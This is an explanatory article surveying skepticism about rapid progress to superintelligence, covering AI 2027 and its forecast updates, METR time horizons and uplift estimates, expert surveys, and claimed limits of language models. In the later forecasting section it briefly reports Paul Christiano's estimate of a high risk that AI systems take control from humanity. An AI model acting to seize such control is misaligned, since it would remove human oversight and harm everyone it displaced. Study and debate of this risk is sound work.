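# Skepticism about rapid progress to superintelligence and the automation of all jobs

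## What the dispute is about

Skeptics about rapid progress to superintelligence reject all or part of the forecast that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will, within a few years, build AI that can do AI research by itself. According to this forecast, progress will then speed up, the resulting systems will far exceed the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and machines will soon do most or all of the work that people are now paid to do. Supporters of the forecast include prominent AI researchers and forecasters with good records. The skeptics include computer scientists, economists, psychologists and philosophers, who disagree about where the forecast goes wrong.

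The systems in question are language models, which are neural networks (very large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers) that learn to predict text. A training program adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at guessing the next word in an enormous quantity of writing. Most developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes whatever led to a success more likely next time. This works best when a computer can do the grading, as it can by running tests on code. Among other things, the two sides disagree about how many valuable skills can be graded this way.

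On its own, a model only produces text. Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes, try again after a failure or pass parts of a job to other copies of itself. People call the combination an agent. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal describes agents that create subagents, forming a group that somewhat resembles a human organization. Most claims about what "AI" can or cannot do are about a model together with its scaffolding, and better scaffolding can improve the results while the model stays the same.

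### Four claims in a chain

The fast view runs through four claims, each of which is supposed to bring about the next:

1. AI automates coding, and then the rest of AI research.
2. Automated research makes AI progress much faster.
3. The faster progress ends in superintelligence, in every field and not just in AI research.
4. Superintelligence transforms the economy within years.

The starting point is coding, and AI already writes a great deal of code. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve whose ceiling lies above 100%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation but never reach it, and humans would always remain better at some important coding task. The modelers think that is unrealistic, so they let the curve reach 100%.

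The predicted next step is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves its successor, so that each generation speeds up the next. As Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, if a company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model does still more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner again. The loop weakens if the company runs short of computing power, training data or ideas.

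People use the term "recursive self-improvement" both more loosely and more strictly than this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as AI accelerating the development of future AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. By the loose definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way. By the strict definition, OpenAI is well short of it by its own account. In October 2026 its agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and the company described humans as still central to the work. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started.

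A fast takeoff, or intelligence explosion, means going from automated AI research to superintelligence in about a year or less. Someone could accept that AI would create a feedback loop by helping to build better AI, yet doubt that the loop would run that fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The paper presents this as an intermediate view between people who doubt the feedback loop altogether and people who expect extreme and lasting acceleration.

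Superintelligence has no precise definition, as Singal says. It usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, a standard that is demanding because it is so broad. A system could outclass all human AI researchers and still be a mediocre negotiator or an unreliable doctor. Proponents of the fast view need to explain why it would soon improve at those other tasks.

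The last claim comes in weaker and stronger versions. In a weaker version, the economy changes beyond recognition but people keep many jobs. Full automation, the stronger version, means that machines do every job, including physical ones, more cheaply or better than people. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, cites the AI researcher François Chollet's remark that AI still needs supervision, and so cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. People who expect rapid progress can accept this remark because it concerns only the present, but it shows how far AI still is from full automation.

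### Direction and speed

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) condenses the chain into three claims, which he collectively calls the "superintelligence perspective". The first, imminent recursive self-improvement, is that AI research will soon be automated and that AI progress will speed up as a result. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third, imminent transformation, is that the world will then change radically very soon, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

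Williams observes that each of these claims combines a direction with a speed and a scale. One can accept that "AI will take over more and more of AI research" but reject the speed and scale in the claim that "it will take over most of it within a few years, and progress will speed up dramatically." Williams is skeptical of the perspective, but he thinks the strongest arguments on his side show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than proponents expect. He also grants that none of the arguments he knows is conclusive.

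A skeptic in this dispute can still think AI is important. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Williams tells Mounk that a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution has begun and will take much less time. Most people would consider that an extreme prediction, and it counts as skepticism only in comparison with forecasts that put the decisive changes a few years away.

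### Where the skeptics break the chain

Some skeptics do reject the direction. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport states in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI." Skeptics of this kind dispute the first claim in the chain. They generally hold that language models lack some ability that research requires, and that more of the same training will not provide it. If they are right, AI never fully automates AI research, the loop stays weak, and the other claims lose their main support. This is the most ambitious form of skepticism and the most vulnerable to new evidence, because each new ability the models gain counts against some version of it.

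Other skeptics accept that AI will do more and more research but doubt that the gains will compound quickly. The technology writer Ramez Naam, a representative of this group, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that current capabilities are impressive but far below what influential forecasts and benchmarks imply. By his adjusted reading of OpenAI's internal data, its models reach 80% success only on real research tasks of around 16 minutes. Skeptics in this group also make the more theoretical argument that ideas may get harder to find as a field advances, in which case harder problems would offset much of the advantage of a larger and faster research force. Those who expect rapid progress reply that AI's ability to find ideas may improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

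The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes that excellent AI researchers would lead to systems that excel at everything. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the view that progress will be fast, quotes Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. This seems to deserve more weight than Pinker gives it as an answer to the complaint that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate. The need for experiment is a different obstacle, because a drug trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond, however intelligent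 its designer is.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, represents those who expect the economy to change slowly whatever the laboratories achieve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Their key idea is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, professions and institutions once it exists. Thompson stresses that "normal" here does not mean harmless or small, since new technologies normally produce bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs.

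Someone can doubt one of these links without doubting the others. A person can expect AI to automate AI research by 2028 and still expect hospitals and courts to take decades to reorganize around it. Someone else can think self-improvement is weak and still expect enormous economic change, because steady progress at the present rate would make AI superhuman in many fields without any explosion. The full forecast, however, requires all four claims to be true. If someone gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the whole chain has a chance of $0.7^4$, or about 24%. These figures are only an illustration, and this reasoning can make the skeptic's case look stronger than it is, since there may be other routes to superintelligence or to a transformed economy than the one the chain describes.

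The dispute is older than language models. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction in the 1900s and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They divide today's participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and distinguish transformationalists who think a radical transformation is inevitable from those who think it is only likely. In their view, the camps disagree mainly about how history and technology work, and much less about technical facts. That description was fair in January 2025, but it now fits the later links in the argument better than the earlier ones, because AI companies have since begun to publish measurements of how much of their own research AI does.

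### The quantities in dispute

Many of the measurements come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that succeeded around half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours.

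An agent with a five-hour horizon usually finishes five-hour tasks much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the fair human comparison is a new hire who does not know the project. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The measure is also nearing its limit, since METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it was using in mid-2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities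 in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organization Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, so it does not depend on any single test. Models get more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, like that of an IQ test. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models are meaningful. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a model ten points ahead of another could be expected to handle tasks about four times as long. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

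Labor uplift is how many times faster people do their own work with AI than without it. An engineer who needs two hours with AI for a job that used to take six has an uplift of three on that job. But people also change what they do once AI is available, so METR (2026) separates uplift on the old tasks from uplift on the new ones, and both from uplift in the value of the work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, mentions colleagues who now generate things like diagrams of all of a project's dependencies, which they would never have coded by hand. AI can speed up such a task enormously and still provide little benefit.

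AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster overall AI progress runs because of AI's help. It is normally smaller than labor uplift, because research also needs experiment compute (the computing power for testing ideas), which faster researchers do not create. Kwa starts his example with Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and only coding got faster, labor uplift would be $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.83, under a standard economic model. (Kwa's central guess is nearer 2.5, since AI may write longer or less useful code.) To estimate overall progress, he uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises labor uplift to the power 0.55 and gives the remaining weight to compute. The resulting acceleration is $2.83^{0.55}$,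 or about 1.77. To double the pace of progress under the same formula, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as fast.

The gap can be wider when researchers estimate their own uplift. According to The Indian Express's report on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff who used the company's strongest internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times normal. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most, but not all, of that speedup to AI.

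## The fast and slow forecasts, and how earlier ones have fared

The best-known version of the fast view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. Much of his reputation as a forecaster comes from a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which got a surprising amount right. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, lists some of the earlier essay's mistakes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The US restricted chip exports to China more than a year sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda never came.

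In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The US government works more closely with its AI companies, China steals the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the leading American model, and an arms race begins.

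The reasoning behind the dates in *AI 2027* is separate from its plot. A supporter of the fast view, writing in the newsletter Interconnects, breaks it into steps. Companies first build a "superhuman coder", which can do all the engineering in AI research. Human researchers without AI would then need perhaps five years to reach the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A company would rather rely on a SAR alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *AI 2027* those five years shrink to months because the superhuman coders do so much of the work.

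Anyone who writes a scenario has to commit to details, most of which will be wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gives a probability of only 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs adopt in the story. The dates were also on the early side, since Kokotajlo says he and his colleagues already had timelines longer than 2027 when they published. It would therefore be fairer to grade the forecast on the pace of progress than to dismiss it because part of the plot didn't come true.

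### How the dates moved

At first the dates moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, replaced the original forecasting model and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the difference came from the modelers' new assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all of the coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the change as a delay to a "doom timeline". Kokotajlo's own guess was now "around 2030", and the new date for superintelligence was 2034.

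The new model's first milestone was the automated coder, AI so useful that the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. To estimate when it would arrive, the forecasters guessed how long METR's time horizon would have to be at that point and extended the trend to that length. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the result is sensitive to one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which controls whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Changing it can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model leaves out the time horizon and gives a date between those two.

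Forecast dates began moving earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the time horizon was doubling faster, every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland) instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The faster doubling time comes from measurements, but the lower requirement is a matter of judgment, and a skeptic could fairly complain that the same update assumed faster progress and required less of it.

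By August the forecasters had become unhappy enough with time horizons to look for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which they preferred. The simplest form of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently made software engineers at AI companies 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

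$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives May 2028.

A skeptic who accepts the exponential but denies almost all of today's uplift would push the forecast back by only two years. Kokotajlo regards an uplift of 1.04, the low end of what a METR study found, as something like a lower bound on the present value. If 1.04 replaces 2 in the formula, the wait becomes about 44 months, and the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2030.

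The stronger objection is to the doubling time. The apparent rise in coding uplift in Anthropic's employee surveys, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, compares two different kinds of average. According to a note by the AI Futures Project, the first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The forecasters also suspect that employees overestimate their own uplift. They point out that a constant bias would leave the growth rate much the same, but nobody knows whether the bias was constant.

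The August median forecasts for the arrival of the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland was very uncertain, giving a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All of these dates assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same answer from the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods. This is some evidence that the answer is robust, but he guessed the parameters for all three, so it is weaker evidence than if different people had chosen them. The group concedes that its members may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland set his own forecast later than the model's to allow for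 mistakes that nobody had noticed yet. He was glad to have done the same with the model behind *AI 2027*, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, when his own median was 2030.

### The update of 10 November 2026

Less than three months later, and five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group drastically changed its forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic and its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

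By Greenblatt's rough formula, researchers would have to work about 2.6 times as fast to produce an acceleration of 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues then compare the figure with their earlier expectations. In their reconstruction of the *AI 2027* trend, AI-attributable acceleration reaches 1.7 only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report on the update. Progress would therefore be about five months ahead of the scenario. It would also be far ahead of the group's August model, which gave less than a 4% chance of acceleration reaching 1.7 by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

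All of the update's authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will exist before 2028. The SAR forecast draws on six methods:

| Method | What it assumes | When a SAR arrives |
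|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent rate, with no further speedup from automation | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | The labor uplift that employees report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has recently | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each additional point on the capabilities index raises uplift by a growing factor, and that growth is linear | July or December 2027 |
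| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better AI software leads to still better software fast enough to sustain an explosion without more hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The existing model is right, in those of its simulated futures that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising ideas, design good experiments and interpret the results. Once AI can do all the coding, taste is the main thing it still needs to qualify as a SAR. The extrapolation estimates when models will match the judgment of a top research team if they keep improving at the present rate. The result is July if the forecasters use their best guess for each parameter, and September if they allow for uncertainty. This is probably the most persuasive of the six methods, since it requires no further acceleration. It also uses the overall pace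 of progress, so it matters little whether AI caused 80% of the recent speedup or 30%. A skeptic would have to argue that the pace will fall back, or that the test scores it relies on are a poor measure of research taste.

The self-reported uplift method gives the latest date and could be wrong in either direction. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, in which case the true date is later. But the method also ignores that automation would itself make uplift grow faster, which would make the true date earlier. For the automation-level method, Lifland and colleagues extend Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI performs at different levels of independence. In September, the company reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This method also leaves out any speedup from automation.

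The fourth row has two dates because nobody knows how much AI was helping a year earlier. If the employees' reports are accurate, AI was already providing some uplift then, and the extrapolation gives December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation then, the whole speedup has happened since, so the trend is steeper and the date becomes July. In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but that result depends mostly on the assumption that a "software-only singularity" is possible, meaning that progress in AI software can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

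The filtered model gives the earliest date and should be treated with the most caution. The forecasters run many simulations, each with different settings for the uncertain parameters, and discard those that fail to reach an acceleration of about 1.7 in November 2026. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September, which is why a SAR follows so quickly. If the forecasters also require an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates get later, because the runs that pass both tests are growing more slowly. But the model gave the observed result less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong. Discarding 96% of its runs doesn't fix it, since the remaining ones may have produced the right number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model failed and look for the cause, without reaching a firm conclusion.

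The six methods that mostly point to 2027 are not independent, so their agreement is weaker corroboration than it appears. Most of them rely on METR's estimate for Anthropic or on what Anthropic and its employees report about themselves. OpenAI's research, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in the rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders also cannot check much of the Anthropic evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A public graph supports the 1.9, as 凤凰网 notes, but the 80%, and therefore the 1.7, has much less public support.

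Some people who follow these forecasts closely and share the group's fears are less confident that progress will be so fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a serious possibility.

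### The wider case for expecting it soon

Some support for the fast view comes from outside the AI Futures Project's models. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had long argued that models are less useful than they look because they lack basic learning abilities that people have. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why he now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

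Patel observes that models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and he thinks AI research is more like mathematics than it appears. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists some measures of progress: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. An AI that became very good at improving these measures could make better AI even if it remained hopeless at most jobs. Patel imagines it making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

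This seems to be the best answer to people who correctly point out that today's models cannot do their jobs. The fast forecast only requires models to excel first at one unusual job, which their developers do themselves, understand well and have a strong incentive to automate. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that a model cannot game. Patel replies that real advances in AI have shown up on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was invented for translation but also worked for predicting text and generating images.

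Paul Christiano makes a similar forecast with much less modeling. He helped invent training models on human feedback, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In his Hinton Lectures, three talks given in a personal capacity in November 2026, he argued that capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. Soon afterwards, he said, there could be billions of AI agents that think faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything.

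Christiano also sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humanity within three years, and a roughly even chance of it if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He considers any figure a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or class of similar past events to base it on. He places much of the risk toward the end of the three years or later, with some of it in the next six to twelve months. Mother Jones reports that even among people who fear such outcomes, the consensus is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

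OpenAI, in *Research acceleration*, sets March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company may announce an ambitious date to attract staff and investors. Still, an outside group now expects a SAR before that date, although a SAR and an automated researcher may not be defined the same way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an even faster extrapolation, in which a naive projection reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration METR measured compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. "Naive" is her own word, and many skeptics deny that the acceleration will compound.

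### What the slow forecasts are forecasts of

Larger groups of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

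Those dates assume that most panelists will agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median probability for that was 80%. Since 2050 is the median date only if that happens, the panel gives AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and its unconditional median must be later. The definition is also demanding, because AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that surpassed all AI researchers, programmers and accountants but remained worse than good therapists would not count.

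Definitions can matter more than this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question, about when machines would be able to take over every occupation in that sense, produced a 50% date of 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, about three times the gap between 2027 and the institute's 2050, although they ought to be close because occupations consist of tasks. It is hard to know what such a survey measures when a change of wording has an effect that large.

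Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, illustrate the problem on a smaller scale. In July 2026 the median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to do well on some academic tests, learn an old video game and pass for human in conversation. The stronger one must also, among other things, assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Someone who expected a machine to replace AI researchers in 2028 might still give a later date for the second question because of the model car.

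Many forecasters also separate what AI can do from what people will use it for. In a prediction debated by readers of Astral Codex Ten, one forecaster gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The forecaster's central scenario then allows up to ten years before AI does half of those jobs. Someone quoting only part of this prediction could easily make it look like either a fast forecast or a slow one.

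Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with much later dates, also turned out to disagree less than their dates suggest, in a discussion that the host had expected to be a debate. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But when both were asked for the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that this is not a huge difference and that civilization needs a plan in either case. Comparing medians can hide this kind of agreement, because someone whose median is 2040 can still consider 2028 a real possibility.

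Definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. TED-AI is at least roughly as demanding as the institute's AGI, since it has to beat top experts and not merely the 90th percentile, although it may fail at a few tasks. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the institute's panel puts its median for AGI more than twenty years later. Part of the remaining gap comes from the conditions attached to each forecast. The project assumes that nobody slows AI down, and the institute's panelists have to agree that AGI has arrived. Timing also contributes, because the panel answered months before METR's assessment, but Lifland's median for the automated coder was already mid-2030 in April, when the survey began. Most of the rest must be disagreement about how much AI will speed up AI research and how quickly skill at research will lead to skill at everything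 else.

### Both sides' records

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real progress with the scenario's. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a pace of about 65% from their assessment of the 2025 predictions. If that pace continued, an automated coder would arrive in 2028. In August 2026 the group raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and how one averages them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. This is a good result for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. The group's error appears to be much smaller than it would be if progress had taken twice as long as the scenario predicted.

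The results behind the average vary widely, however. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic points out that in the 65% assessment, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The overall grade came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. The critic concedes that AI companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted level, and one of the forecasters replies that it has since exceeded the prediction. That is a fair point, because customers pay for results and few care about benchmarks, though revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing power a company has to sell.

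The AI Futures Project also reports some plain misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. Anthropic and OpenAI are less secure than the fictional company is by then, because they are not yet secure against existing AI agents. The largest quantitative error was about public opinion, since the group's chosen survey showed no rise in how important people thought AI was. The group did better on coding automation in early 2026 and on the lead of American models over Chinese ones, which the scenario put at six months and the group now puts at about seven.

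The grade for uplift matters most because the whole forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research. Uplift was the weakest result in the assessment of the 2025 predictions. By November 2026, if the group's reading of METR is correct, AI-attributable acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two quantities differ somewhat, and part of the early shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. But a reversal this large suggests that nobody has been measuring AI's effect on the speed of research very well. Naam contends that the gap between the scenario and reality on OpenAI's real research tasks was still growing between June and October.

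The forecast of less than 4% is the clearest failure on the fast side, and it is awkward for both camps because it erred toward slowness. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later largely because its builders expected less acceleration before full automation, and METR's estimate suggests that they should have kept their earlier assumption. Others made the same error. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. He thinks they should all have changed their minds months earlier, given what the companies were already reporting.

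Someone who doubts the fast view might instead conclude that these forecasts give little reason to plan for any particular year, since within a year the same people moved from "around 2030" for one milestone to 2027 for a harder one, based on a few new data points. It counts in the group's favor that its dates have moved in both directions, because forecasters who only ever postponed the event, or only ever brought it closer, would be failing to learn from their mistakes. But the size of the changes still shows how little the available evidence settles.

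The slow forecasters have erred in the same direction, by underestimating progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Similarly, the AI Impacts survey's 50% date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later.

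On Metaculus, by contrast, the forecast dates have recently moved later. At the beginning of 2025 the median for the first general AI system was about 2031. By July 2026 it had moved back by about a year and a half, so general AI was still forecast to be roughly as many years away. Skeptics can reasonably cite this, because the forecasters saw the same rapid benchmark gains as everyone else and did not conclude that general AI was any closer. However, the July figures predate METR's assessment.

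The two records are hard to compare because the slow forecasts' most important dates are decades away. Only their shorter-range predictions can be tested now. Those have mostly concerned benchmarks, where the experts have been too cautious, though skeptics can reply that their doubts were never about benchmarks.

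## Whether language models lack abilities that scaling will not supply

Some skeptics think language models lack a necessary ability that more data, computing power and scaffolding will not supply, but they disagree about which ability it is. Their candidates overlap yet lead to different predictions, and some of those predictions have fared much worse than others.

### The proposed gaps

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal simulator that predicts the results of actions. He holds that text leaves out most of what a child or a cat learns about the physical world by watching it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a machine that uses a world model to plan. It simulates several sequences of actions, estimates how bad each outcome would be and picks the best. The machine predicts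 an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel of a video, because most of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is unpredictable and useless.

In his talks LeCun has added a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has a probability $e$ of going wrong at each word and can never recover from a wrong word. The chance that an answer of $n$ words stays correct is then

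$$(1-e)^n$$

If $e$, the chance of an error in each word, is 0.1%, an answer of a thousand words has about a 37% chance of being right, and one of ten thousand words has almost no chance. On this argument, language models should fail at anything long.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more concerned with generalization. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it trains only on even numbers, which all end in 0, it gets odd numbers wrong, although a person would see the rule immediately. Marcus concludes that neural networks do well only on cases like those they trained on, because they don't represent rules that apply to any input. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he recommends hybrids of neural networks and the rule-based programs of older AI. If he is right, language models will keep making confident, sometimes silly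 mistakes however large they get, especially in unusual situations.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had. Enough training data can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task, so a high test score is little evidence of intelligence unless one also knows how the system was trained for it. Chollet therefore expected language models to struggle with puzzles that are easy for people but resemble nothing in the training data.

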